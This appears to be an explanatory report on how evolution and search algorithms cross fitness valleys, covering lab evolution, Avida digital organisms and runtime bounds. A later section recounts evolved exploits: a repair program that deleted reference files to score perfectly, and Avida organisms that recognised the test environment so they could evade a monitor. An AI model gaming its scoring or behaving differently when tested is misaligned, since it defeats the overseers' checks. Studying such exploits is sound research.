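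*Have you tried turning it off and on again?* (Carpenter, Feist and colleagues, 2023) recommends this approach for laboratory evolution, in which researchers breed microbes for a desired trait. It describes three ways to vary the selection. Researchers can relax it for a while so that most mutants survive, switch to a related goal, or temporarily select against the trait they want. The reasoning behind the third is that some of the many ways down from a local peak lead to the foot of a higher one.

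One experiment used TEM-1, a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics, and selected variants with lower resistance first, then those with the highest. Resistance increased four times as much as under constant selection for high resistance. A second experiment grew 4,000 yeast mutants under a shortage of carbon, a shortage of nitrogen, or the two in alternation. A single mutant ended up as more than half of the population under either constant shortage, while the most common one made up only 3 per cent under alternation. The yeast result shows that alternation preserves variety, which gives a population more starting points, but it does not show that any of the yeast crossed a valley.

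Alternating environments can also hinder the search. If the second environment lowers the intermediate's fitness by 3 per cent instead of raising it, the average reduction rises to 2 per cent and the wait doubles. If the second environment is bad for the finished combination, the population may lose it again. Choosing a helpful environment can also require knowledge that natural selection lacks. An experimenter who picks a related goal because it shares steps with the real one is doing part of the planning. Selecting downward requires much less knowledge, so the TEM-1 result is more relevant to blind search.

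### Luck that does not come from the two genes

Cells with identical genes often divide at different speeds, and daughter cells partly inherit the difference. Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, simulated 100 such cells facing a fitness valley 5 per cent deep. A harmful mutation that arises in an unusually fast cell can spread because the cell's descendants remain fast for a while. This makes sequential fixation more likely, in which the harmful mutation takes over the population before the next mutation arises.

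The speed difference helps only if it lasts long enough. In the main version of the model, differences that lasted one to ten generations had no noticeable effect over the 3,650 generations simulated, while longer ones sped up the crossing. When the duration was random, an average of a little over three generations was enough, probably because a few differences lasted much longer. Both durations are biologically plausible, since fluctuations in gene activity can last for three or four divisions of a human cell and chemical marks on DNA for more than 20. The effect was strongest in populations of intermediate size. In smaller ones, chance often fixes the intermediate anyway, and in populations of several thousand or more, tunneling is the fastest route.

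Random variation that isn't inherited can also help, if it raises the average fitness of the intermediate. Mohanty, Sappington and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, modeled an intermediate genotype that usually produces an organism with low fitness but sometimes, by chance, produces one as fit as the original. They call the fit version a "phenotypic bridge". In their simulations, even a 5 per cent chance of the fit version noticeably sped up the valley crossing.

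A bridge helps more in deep valleys. If the poor version reproduces at 99 per cent of the normal rate, a 5 per cent bridge reduces the intermediate's average disadvantage from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, which makes little difference. If the poor version reproduces at only 10 per cent of the normal rate, the same bridge raises the intermediate's average fitness from 0.10 to 0.145. By the equations of Mohanty and colleagues, that shortens the crossing by about a third when mutations are rare. In their model, only the intermediate varies in this way. If the finished combination also sometimes produced a poor organism, its average fitness would fall and crossing the valley would bring a smaller advantage.

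Mutations elsewhere in the genome can have a similar effect to inherited differences in speed. In a rapidly adapting population, some individuals carry many beneficial mutations, and a harmful one that arises among them can spread along with the rest. Van Egeren and colleagues cite a model of HIV by Richard Neher and Boris Shraiman in which greater competition between such lineages increased both sequential fixation and tunneling. But in fully asexual populations, rapid adaptation tends to lengthen the wait for a valley crossing. Most new mutants arise in families that fitter competitors will soon replace, so few families of single mutants last long enough to acquire the second mutation. This competition also eliminates ordinary beneficial mutations, so valley crossings can still make up a larger share of the adaptations that succeed.

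### Uphill routes around a valley

Allowing more kinds of change can turn a local peak into a point that search can improve on, because one of the new changes may raise the score. In the two-part design from the beginning, ab scores 1.00, Ab and aB score 0.99, and AB scores 1.10. Suppose we add a third part that starts as c and can change to C. Changing c to C raises the original design's score to 1.01, then changing a to A raises it to 1.03, and changing b to B raises it to 1.08. Changing C back to c gives the AB design, which scores 1.10. This route takes four changes instead of two, but each one improves the score. Because the third part ends as it began, someone comparing only the start and the end would see two changes with a valley between them.

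If every variant had an independent random fitness, a variant with *n* neighbors would be a local peak with probability 1/(n + 1), because it would have to be the best of n + 1 variants. On Jain and Krug's landscapes, with two forms at each of 15 sites, that is one variant in 16. With 20 forms at each site, as in a protein, every variant has 285 neighbors and only one in 286 is a peak. The total number of peaks still increases, because the number of variants grows much faster than the fraction that are peaks shrinks, but a randomly chosen variant is less likely to be stuck.

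*Game changing mutation* (Edhan and Hellman, 2025) uses game theory to apply this idea to sexual populations. It treats each gene as a player choosing among the forms available in the population, with the organism's fitness as every player's payoff. Without new mutations, the population settles at a local peak, a combination that no single player can improve. A mutation gives one player another form to choose. If switching to that form doesn't improve on the old combination, the population returns to it. Otherwise the population leaves it and average fitness rises. In this model, a mutation gets the population past a valley by opening a way off the peak, so average fitness never has to fall. How often mutations do this depends on the landscape.

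### How likely an uphill route is

Accessibility percolation theory estimates the probability that an uphill path exists between two distant variants. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (Krug, 2019) reviews results for landscapes in which each variant's fitness is random and independent of the others'. Whether a path goes uphill depends only on how the variants rank, so a variant's fitness can be expressed as the share of variants that are worse.

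The simplest case allows only direct paths, on which every change brings the variant closer to the target. If the two variants differ in ℓ places, there are ℓ! possible orders (ℓ × (ℓ − 1) × … × 1). A path goes uphill if all ℓ − 1 intermediates have a fitness between that of the start and that of the target, and if they also come in increasing order. If the fitness difference between start and target is β, the first condition holds with probability β^(ℓ−1) and the second with probability 1/(ℓ − 1)!. The expected number of uphill paths is therefore

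ℓ! × β^(ℓ−1) / (ℓ − 1)! = ℓ × β^(ℓ−1)

For a difference of 0.9, this gives about 3.3 paths for five changes, 0.29 for 50 and 0.003 for 100. Direct uphill paths over long distances therefore rarely exist unless the start is among the very worst variants. The average can also be misleading, because if the target is the best variant and the start is random, the expected number of paths is exactly one at any distance, yet most landscapes have no such path and a few have many.

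An uphill path is much more likely to exist if the search can take detours, either by undoing an earlier change or by changing a site to a form found in neither the start nor the target. For long sequences that differ at every site, an uphill path then almost certainly exists if β is above a threshold. The next table gives this threshold for different numbers of forms per site, and the variants from which an uphill path to the best variant would then exist.

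| Forms per site | Threshold | Starting variants with an uphill path to the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | The worst 12 per cent |
| 4, as in DNA | 0.51 | The worst 49 per cent |
| 20, as in proteins | 0.16 | The worst 84 per cent |

A mathematical proof establishes the threshold for two forms. For 4 or 20 forms, the proof shows only that paths disappear below the threshold, but simulations suggest that they also appear above it.

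More forms help only if a site can change freely from one to another. Krug also considers sites whose forms are arranged in a row, so that each form can change only into the one before or after it. With three or more forms, there is almost never an uphill path that takes every site from one end of its row to the other. A dial that turns one notch at a time is an example, and adding notches makes the problem harder.

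Completely random fitness is a pessimistic assumption for most real systems. Similar variants tend to have similar fitness, and even a slight general upward trend makes uphill paths more common. The theory is optimistic in another way, because a population may miss a path that exists. At every step, other beneficial changes may lead it to a lower peak.

### What measured landscapes look like

Daniel Weinreich and colleagues constructed all 32 combinations of five mutations in the TEM-1 gene that together increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. Of the 120 orders in which the mutations could occur, only 18 increased resistance at every step. Krug reports a later analysis that allowed mutations to be reversed. This raised the number of possible paths from 120 to more than 18 billion, but the number of uphill paths only from 18 to 27. Detours therefore add few uphill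 paths when there are five sites with two forms each.

Indirect paths matter more when each site can take many forms. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), Wu, Dai and colleagues studied four sites in GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. Each site can hold any of 20 amino acids, which gives 160,000 variants. Many direct paths ran into a valley because two changes were each harmful alone but beneficial together. Indirect paths often led around these valleys by adding a mutation and later losing it.

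In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. With the drug present, the landscape had 514 peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest ones. A population could often reach several different peaks from the same starting point, so where it ended up depended heavily on chance. We therefore can't infer much from the number of local peaks about how often evolution gets stuck on a low one.

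A single mutation can also change which routes are open. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025) describes an antibody mutation that makes the highest peak easier to reach but reduces the number of paths to it. In simulated evolution, successful populations tended to acquire such mutations early, and later ones made the landscape smoother. Dividing the population into separate places made its paths more varied.

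None of these studies measures how often genes cross valleys in nature. Nelson and Grishin estimated this for their simulated proteins, using mutation rates based on human mitochondrial DNA. They followed the ancestry of individual genes over about six million years, roughly the period of human evolution. For proteins of 16 amino acids, about 7 per cent of the genes had crossed a valley with a scaled depth (2 × N × s) of more than 17.8, and about 3 per cent had crossed one deeper than 27.8. Extrapolating to a protein twice as long, they estimated a probability of about 10 per cent of crossing a valley with a scaled depth of around 30.

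With the assumed population size of 2,500, a scaled depth of 30 corresponds to a fitness disadvantage of only 0.6 per cent. Selection would normally prevent such a mutation from taking over the population, so tunneling matters, but the disadvantage is still small in absolute terms. In the deepest crossings, the second mutation mostly changed the same site back to an amino acid similar to the original, so these populations largely repaired the damage from the first mutation, which is easier than completing a new design. The estimate agrees with an earlier one for the mitochondrial RNA molecules that help build proteins, where paired nucleotides appear to have crossed valleys with a scaled depth of about 50.

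### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with 12 populations of *E. coli* grown from nearly identical bacteria. They have been transferred to fresh flasks of the same medium ever since. The bacteria live on glucose, but the medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Lenski explains in the LTEE's *Evolution of Novelty* that he kept the environment as simple as possible, which limited the opportunity for new functions. Nevertheless, after about 31,500 generations, one population began to grow on citrate.

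Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether growth on citrate had required earlier mutations by restarting evolution from frozen samples of the same population. They found no citrate users among more than eight trillion cells of the original strain, but samples from later generations produced them significantly more often. Some earlier mutation had therefore made the change more likely. Blount and colleagues (2012) identified the mutation that started growth on citrate. It duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a gene for importing citrate next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present.

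At least one of the early mutations that led to citrate use in the Lenski evolution experiment was useful for another reason, although this multi-step innovation appears to have had a long silent period. Quandt and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment*, traced the mutation to the gene for citrate synthase, an enzyme in the cell's central metabolism. The mutation helped the bacteria grow on acetate and helped the first weak citrate users survive. After further mutations had improved growth on citrate, it became harmful, and new mutations in the same gene reversed its effect.

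Leon and colleagues (2018) found an even simpler reason for part of the delay. They inserted the mutation that starts growth on citrate into bacteria from different points in the population's history. The mutation was already slightly beneficial in the original strain, so there was no valley at that stage. Other mutations that improved growth on glucose were more beneficial and spread first. Selection for these immediate gains created a valley, because some of them made the citrate mutation harmful. Only later changes made it useful again. The case is therefore poor evidence that evolution can cross a valley, but it shows how competition from easier gains can keep a population from a better design for thousands of generations.

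### Why a designed landscape may be different

The measured landscapes cover a tiny part of what can change in an organism. The TEM-1 study included five mutations, the GB1 study four sites in one protein, and the DHFR study nine positions in one gene, while the *E. coli* genome has more than four million base pairs. A variant that looks like a peak in such a study may have an uphill path through a mutation that nobody measured. The choice of mutations can also make a landscape look easier to climb than it is. Researchers often start with a combination that has already evolved and test the mutations in it. These mutations have already survived selection, so they are unlikely to show much sign epistasis, according to the antibody study.

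Natural landscapes also have no designer trying to block the side routes. Proteins offer many detours because most sites can take many forms and small changes often have small effects. A safeguard can be built without either property. On the silent combination lock, for example, an extra dial creates no detour. In the random landscapes of percolation theory, by contrast, every variant has its own score, which gives local search something to follow almost everywhere. More dimensions help an attacker get around a safeguard like the lock only if some of them lead outside it, for instance to a hinge the designer forgot, and if partial progress there improves the score.

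## What happened when digital organisms were rewarded only for the finished feature?

Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Biologists can remove the rewards for intermediate steps to see whether a complex feature still evolves, which they cannot do in living organisms. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used digital organisms to study how one difficult logic function evolves. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the difficult one.

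### How Avida works

The experiments ran on Avida, a software platform for digital evolution. Each organism is a short program built from 26 possible instructions, and it uses some of them to copy itself one instruction at a time. Random copying mistakes make some offspring differ from their parent. Each new organism overwrites another, which kept the population at 3,600, and organisms that copy themselves faster displace the rest. A mutation's effect on fitness depends on what the changed program does, not on a value assigned by the researchers.

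Organisms need energy to execute their instructions, and they get more of it by performing logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. Their only logic instruction is nand, which returns 0 if two binary digits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. For any other function, a program has to combine nands with instructions that read, move and output numbers. The difficult function is EQU ("equals"), which returns 1 wherever two numbers have the same digit and 0 wherever they differ. It takes at least five nands, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The shortest program the researchers wrote for it has 19 instructions.

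In the standard environment, eight simpler functions also earned energy. A function that needs *n* nands multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2ⁿ (2 for the easiest functions, 32 for EQU), but only once in the organism's lifetime. An answer with 31 of the 32 digits right earned nothing, so any reward on the way to EQU had to come from a different function that already worked and shared some of the same parts.

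The ancestor could copy itself but perform no logic functions. Of its 50 instructions, 35 were blanks that did nothing. Even the easiest function required more than one mutation, so every population needed at least two mutations before it earned its first reward.

### With and without the simpler rewards

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 per cent) |
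| EQU and six or seven of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34 per cent) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, each leaving out a different simpler function or pair of functions. EQU evolved at least once in all of them, so no single function or pair was necessary. The difference between 46 and 34 per cent is small enough to be due to chance.

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. They tested more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Together, the 50 populations tried about a billion programs.

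A billion is very few for a search without feedback. Lenski and colleagues calculated that 16 mutations could in principle have turned the ancestor into an organism that performs EQU. If 16 positions change at random among 26 instructions, the chance of getting all of them right at once is about one in 4 × 10^22. The real odds were better, perhaps much better, because many different programs perform EQU. When the simpler functions were rewarded, the lineages that evolved EQU took a much longer route, with between 51 and 721 steps before it appeared. A step here is a generation in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent.

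The failure of all 50 populations to evolve EQU does not show that it cannot evolve without simpler rewards. If each population had a 6 per cent chance of evolving it in the time allowed (about 16,000 generations of the ancestor), all 50 would still fail about one time in 22. The experiment also did not test any number of simpler rewards between six and none, so we cannot tell from it how few would have been enough.

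### One lineage, step by step

Avida records every ancestor, so the researchers could trace the winning lineage in one successful population one mutation at a time. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent and may have spread only because beneficial mutations followed soon after.

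Two of the mutations cut fitness by more than half. One damaged the copying process, and the next mutation repaired the damage. The other came at step 110, immediately before EQU appeared, and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest functions. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, and one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU.

The researchers then reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, and EQU disappeared, so the lineage had crossed a real valley. By the reward table alone, losing NAND halved the energy supply. The next mutation produced EQU, which multiplied the supply by 32, but it also destroyed AND, another simpler function, which divided the supply by four. The lineage ended up about four times fitter than before the harmful mutation.

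This is stochastic tunneling through an extremely small group of mutants, and the experiment's settings made it much easier than in most organisms. Any particular change to an instruction occurs about once in 10,000 copies, a thousand times more often than a mutation in the running example in earlier sections. A population of 3,600 would need roughly 10,000 to 30,000 generations, by the tunneling estimate, to cross a valley this deep by one particular pair of mutations. One or two runs last about that long, so we should expect an occasional crossing.

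Lenski and colleagues made the same check in all 23 successful populations. The mutation just before EQU was harmful in five of them, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. The number of populations that needed a harmful mutation could be higher than three, because the check went back only one step.

In the lineage above, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. The ancestor had lacked 27 of the 35, and 26 of those were in place before EQU first worked. Across the 23 populations, the parent of the first EQU organism already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, and the mutation that produced EQU usually broke at least one of them. In 20 populations, that mutation would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded.

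Shared parts can also make a function hard to lose. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, one environment rewarded EQU and penalized AND, yet only 47 of 100 populations lost AND.

### Evolution without harmful mutations

A lineage that used a harmful mutation might have reached the same fitness by another route. To test whether valley crossings matter in the long run, Arthur Covert compared normal evolution with evolution in which harmful mutations were blocked, as described in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010). Whenever an offspring had a mutation, Avida first ran it on a separate virtual processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. In some treatments, the software cancelled any harmful mutation, so the offspring was identical to its parent. Cancelling mutations reduces the supply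 of new variants, which could itself slow evolution, so in other treatments the software replaced each harmful mutation with another random one, repeating until it found one that was allowed.

The strictest treatment replaced lethal mutations as well as other harmful ones, so a lineage's fitness could only rise or stay the same. In each treatment, 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms evolved for about 45,000 generations, with all nine functions rewarded. Covert allowed only changes to single instructions, so no double mutation could cross a fitness valley in one step.

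Populations with normal mutations reached a significantly higher median fitness than those in each of the five treatments without harmful mutations. However, each of those treatments had at least one population that matched the fittest population with normal mutations. Some routes led to the highest fitness without any drop in fitness along the way, but populations found them less often than routes that included a drop.

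Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) report in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* that substantially raising or lowering the mutation rate reduced or removed the benefit of harmful mutations, but sexual recombination did not. A new logic function in Avida at least doubles an organism's energy, which is probably too large an advantage for recombination to undo.

Useful valley crossings were rare. In a blog post about the article, Covert reports that 36 harmful mutations across the 50 populations became part of a beneficial combination and opened the way to further improvements. Only 11 of them proved necessary for the population's continued evolution. To test whether a mutation was necessary, Covert restarted evolution from the organism that carried it and from that organism's parent, with harmful mutations switched off in both cases.

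One case in the dissertation resembles the history of citrate use in *E. coli*, where easy gains created the valley. In Avida, an earlier mutation that made copying slightly faster had spread widely, but it also made EQU difficult or impossible to evolve. The "harmful" mutation replaced this improvement.

*From Bad to Good*, which simulated RNA molecules, gives a higher estimate of how often harmful mutations contribute. Populations of 1,000 molecules evolved toward a target shape, and molecules closer to that shape had higher fitness. Nearly a third of the mutations in the successful lineage were harmful when they arose. More than half of these later became neutral or beneficial because of another mutation, which typically arose well before the harmful one had spread through the population.

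Population size mattered in Avida roughly as the theory of valley crossing predicts. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) evolved 100 populations at each of several sizes for 250,000 generations. Surviving populations of ten organisms acquired a median of four logic functions, populations of 1,000 or 10,000 acquired a median of one, and populations of intermediate size acquired a median of zero. The small populations accumulated slightly harmful insertions, and the longer genomes gave them more material for new functions. The large populations found rare insertions that were beneficial at once. However, 47 of the 100 populations of ten died out, and the advantage of small populations disappeared when deletions were nine times as common as insertions.

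These experiments are consistent with the EQU-only result. Blind search in Avida crossed valleys one mutation wide, even deep ones, and did better as a result, but it never completed a route that needed more than a dozen changes in place before any were rewarded. By the tunneling formula, a second mutation as harmful as the loss of NAND would have multiplied the wait by about 5,000. A run of 16,000 generations is long enough for one such step, but almost never for two in a row.

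### Who put the path there?

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that can be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved when they removed the rewards for the simpler functions.

The reply is a sound defense of the theory that complex features arise through simpler useful ones, because the theory doesn't require every complex feature to have such a route. But it leaves open how often a route exists in a landscape that nobody designed to contain one. The reward table gave a bonus for every simpler function of one or two inputs, except a trivial one that just repeats its input, and the bonus grew with difficulty. Exploits have no such table, so their partial versions are rewarded only if they happen to be useful for something else.

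The size of the rewards also matters. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, criticized earlier Avida studies for using extremely large fitness effects. When they reduced the effect of a new function to about 7.5 per cent or less, no new functions evolved and populations lost the ones they already had. At about 20 per cent, half the functions evolved.

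Avida's high mutation rate is probably part of the reason. EQU depended on a median of 28 instructions in the 23 successful populations. At the error rate Lenski and colleagues used, about 7 per cent of copies would have an error in at least one of those instructions, so selection could not maintain EQU if the reward were much smaller than that. Simpler functions need fewer instructions and should survive with smaller rewards. A real organism with a far lower mutation rate could build on much smaller advantages, so the thresholds that Nelson and Sanford found do not carry over to biology. But in any system, the advantage of an intermediate step has to outweigh the rate at which mutation destroys it.

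### Did partial versions of evolved exploits pay?

Evolving programs have often found exploits that surprised their designers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. The collection contains no exploits that evolution missed, so it cannot show how often blind search succeeds. The anecdotes also rarely describe the ancestors that led to the finished trick, but you can usually work out from the scoring rules whether a partial version of the trick would have earned anything.

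Some of the best-known exploits can be reached through small changes that each raise fitness. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A slightly taller body presumably picks up slightly more speed as it falls, so each small increase in height would have raised the score.

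In 1997, Robert Feldt's program found an exploit while evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The score was better when the mechanical stress was lower. The evolved software applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted into the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress and gave a perfect score. Increasing the force gradually from a sensible value would have made the score worse until the overflow, yet evolution found the exploit almost immediately. Probably a program could reach an enormous force in one change, or some of the first random programs already used one. If so, there was a valley for a search that adjusts the force gradually, but not for the search Feldt ran.

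GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, found an exploit with no obvious partial payoff. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring function gave perfect scores to that program and its peers because it had nothing to compare their output with. The exploit required a scoring function that treats a missing file as a perfect match. The researchers had unknowingly written one, so the search only had to find the deletion. The sudden perfect scores are what we would expect from a short jump across a plateau, although the anecdote doesn't include the number of edits the deletion took.

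An exploit can take many actions without requiring search to cross a long gap in fitness. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a way to complete the first level that made the game keep awarding points instead of moving on. It scored nearly a million, against a previous record of about 24,000. The exploit takes many moves, but ordinary play on the first level also scores points, so selection already favored policies that got most of the way to the exploit.

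The anecdote closest to a multi-step exploit comes from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to stop organisms from evolving faster replication. He had the system test every new mutant in an isolated environment and eliminate it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they recognized them, so they passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

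Faster replication was fatal without the disguise, so the disguise had to evolve first. That order was possible because an organism that stopped only on the test inputs would pass the test and lose little or nothing outside it, where those inputs hardly ever occurred. Any later mutation for speed would then go undetected. On this reading, the path to the exploit was a fitness plateau followed by a slope, which fits the delay before replication rates rose. The plateau's width depends on how many instructions it took to recognize the inputs.

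Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the real one. The organisms then evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. A mutant that performs such a task half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow when it is tested, and so of passing. If it passes, its unmutated descendants keep the advantage without being tested again. A mutant that performs the task one time in ten passes nine times out of ten and gains a little, so organisms benefited however often they performed the task. Ofria finally stopped this exploit by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the real environment and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

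## How does the cost of jumping a gap grow in search algorithms?

The time a search algorithm needs to jump a gap usually grows as a power of the problem's size, and the exponent is the number of changes that must be made at once. Computer scientists have proved this for simple evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution by random mutation and selection. Their test functions are artificial, but the width and depth of each valley are known exactly, so researchers can calculate how much a modification to the algorithm helps.

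### A gap of k bits

The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, keeps a single string of *n* bits. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. One bit flips per trial on average, but any number can flip, so the algorithm has some chance of reaching any string in one trial.

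The standard test is the Jump function, which has a gap of *k* bits. The score rises with the number of ones until *k* zeros are left, then collapses, and only the string of all ones scores higher. If |x| is the number of ones in a string, the score is

- |x| + k, if |x| is at most n − k or equal to n;
- n − |x|, otherwise.

With 100 bits and a gap of three, a string with 97 ones scores 100, one with 98 scores 2, one with 99 scores 1, and the string of all ones scores 103. Inside the gap, fewer ones give a higher score, so a search that follows rising scores moves away from the best string.

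Climbing to the edge of the gap is easy. If the score is simply the number of ones, the (1+1) EA needs about e × n × ln n trials to reach the top, or roughly 1,250 for 100 bits. At the edge, however, the algorithm rejects every string inside the gap, so it has to flip all *k* zeros in one trial. The probability of that is 1/n^k. It must also leave the other n − k bits alone, which happens with a probability of at least 1/e, or 37 per cent. The chance of success per trial is therefore at least 1/(e × n^k), and the expected wait is at most

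e × n^k

The table gives this wait for 100 bits. The exact values are up to 10 per cent lower.

| Missing bits (k) | Expected trials | Time at a million trials per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 × 10^4 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^6 | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^10 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 9 million years |

Each additional missing bit multiplies the wait by *n*, while bits the algorithm can set one at a time add very little to it. Biological populations can cross gaps faster by tunneling, but the (1+1) EA cannot, because it keeps only one string and never accepts a worse one.

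### Accepting losses

Some algorithms sometimes accept a worse string, so they can walk through a valley instead of jumping over it. The Metropolis algorithm flips one random bit per trial. It always accepts the new string if it scores at least as well as the current one, and accepts a loss of δ points with probability e^(−δ/T). It accepts losses more often at a higher temperature *T*.

A similar algorithm comes from population genetics. Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues (2015), in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution*, turned the "strong selection, weak mutation" model (SSWM) into a search algorithm. Mutations in this model are so rare that the population is nearly always all one type, so a single string can stand for it. If a mutation changes the score by Δ, the algorithm accepts it with the probability that Kimura derived for fixation,

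(1 − e^(−2βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−2NβΔ))

where *N* is the population size and β the strength of selection. Unlike Metropolis, SSWM can also reject an improvement, just as a population can lose a beneficial mutation by chance.

In both algorithms, settings that make it easy to go down into a valley can make it impossible to climb a hill. When a string of 100 bits has 99 ones, 99 of the 100 possible flips make it worse, so an algorithm that accepts more than a few per cent of such losses will slide back faster than it climbs. Metropolis can climb efficiently only if it accepts a loss of one point with a probability of at most about (ln n)/n. It then accepts a loss of *d* points with a probability of about ((ln n)/n)^d, so accepting such a loss is nearly as rare as flipping *d* particular bits at once.

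The Cliff function's score is the number of ones, except that it drops sharply once fewer than *m* zeros are left and then rises again up to the best string. An algorithm that accepts the drop once can climb from there. In the original version of the function, the drop is so large that only the best string scores higher than the edge of the cliff, and the (1+1) EA's expected time grows as n^m. Paixão and colleagues proved that SSWM is faster on very wide cliffs, but not by much. In their bound, each extra bit of width multiplies the time by about 0.9n instead of n.

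In *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023), the size of the drop, *d*, can vary independently of the width. The (1+1) EA then has to flip only about *d* + 2 of the *m* remaining zeros to reach a higher score. On large problems with wide cliffs, Doerr and colleagues obtained these bounds:

- Metropolis at its best temperature takes at least about e^d × (n/m)^(d+2) trials.
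- The (1+1) EA at its best mutation rate takes at most about (e × n/m)^(d+2) trials, if *d* is a whole number.

The second expression is e² times the first, so Metropolis can be at most about seven times faster. If *d* is not a whole number, the (1+1) EA is typically faster. In experiments with 150 bits, a drop of three points and widths from 8 to 32, Metropolis was clearly slower than the (1+1) EA at all three temperatures.

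One reason is that Metropolis usually returns to the edge after accepting the drop. With 150 bits and a width of eight, the first string beyond the edge has 143 ones and seven zeros. Flipping any of the ones leads back to the edge, which scores higher, so Metropolis returns about 95 per cent of the time. Jump is harder still because the slope inside the gap also leads back, and Metropolis needs exponential time on it.

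### Length and depth

Accepting losses works much better in a narrow valley with only one way forward and one way back. *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) studies such valleys. Each valley lies along a long path of strings in which neighbors differ by one bit, and every string off the path has a very poor score. From any point inside the valley, a mutation is equally likely to lead forward or back.

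Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits, and the score falls from 10 to 0 in ten steps and then rises to 20 in another ten. The first point that scores as well as the start is 15 steps away. The (1+1) EA has to cover that distance in a single jump, which takes about 10^60 trials to succeed. Metropolis can cross the valley one step at a time, and if it accepts a one-point loss 37 per cent of the time, it needs about a billion trials.

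If we double all the scores, the (1+1) EA takes just as long, because the distance it has to jump is the same. Metropolis at the same temperature takes more than 10,000 times longer. Oliveto and colleagues proved that, in general, the time grows exponentially with the length of the valley if the algorithm keeps only improvements, and with the depth of the valley if it accepts losses. Doubling the temperature too would cancel Metropolis's slowdown, since only the ratio of depth to temperature matters. But one temperature cannot suit valleys of very different depths, and the temperature also has to be low enough for climbing.

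A series of valleys is much easier to cross than one long valley. Oliveto and colleagues also studied paths with many valleys in a row, each ending at a higher peak than the last. For Metropolis and SSWM, the total time is roughly the time for one valley multiplied by the number of valleys. The algorithm rarely has to cross the same valley again, because each new peak is higher than the ones before it.

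Whether an algorithm should accept losses also depends on how many strings make up the peak and the valley around it. In *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Dang and Lehre (2026) studied populations in which each generation replaces the one before, including its best members. When a peak has few strings, most mutations lead off it, and when the valley is broad, many mutations of a valley string stay in the valley or lead to something better. The population can then leave the peak even though the peak scores higher. Dang and Lehre proved that, with suitable settings, such populations need only polynomial time on functions with sparse enough peaks and dense enough valleys. On some of these functions, any algorithm that always keeps its best strings needs exponential time.

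### Larger mutations

The standard mutation rate is too low for an algorithm that jumps wide gaps. The best rate for a gap of *k* bits in a string of *n* bits is k/n, which flips *k* bits per trial on average. The expected wait on Jump is then about (e × n/k)^k. This still grows as n^k when the string gets longer, but with a much smaller constant than at the standard rate.

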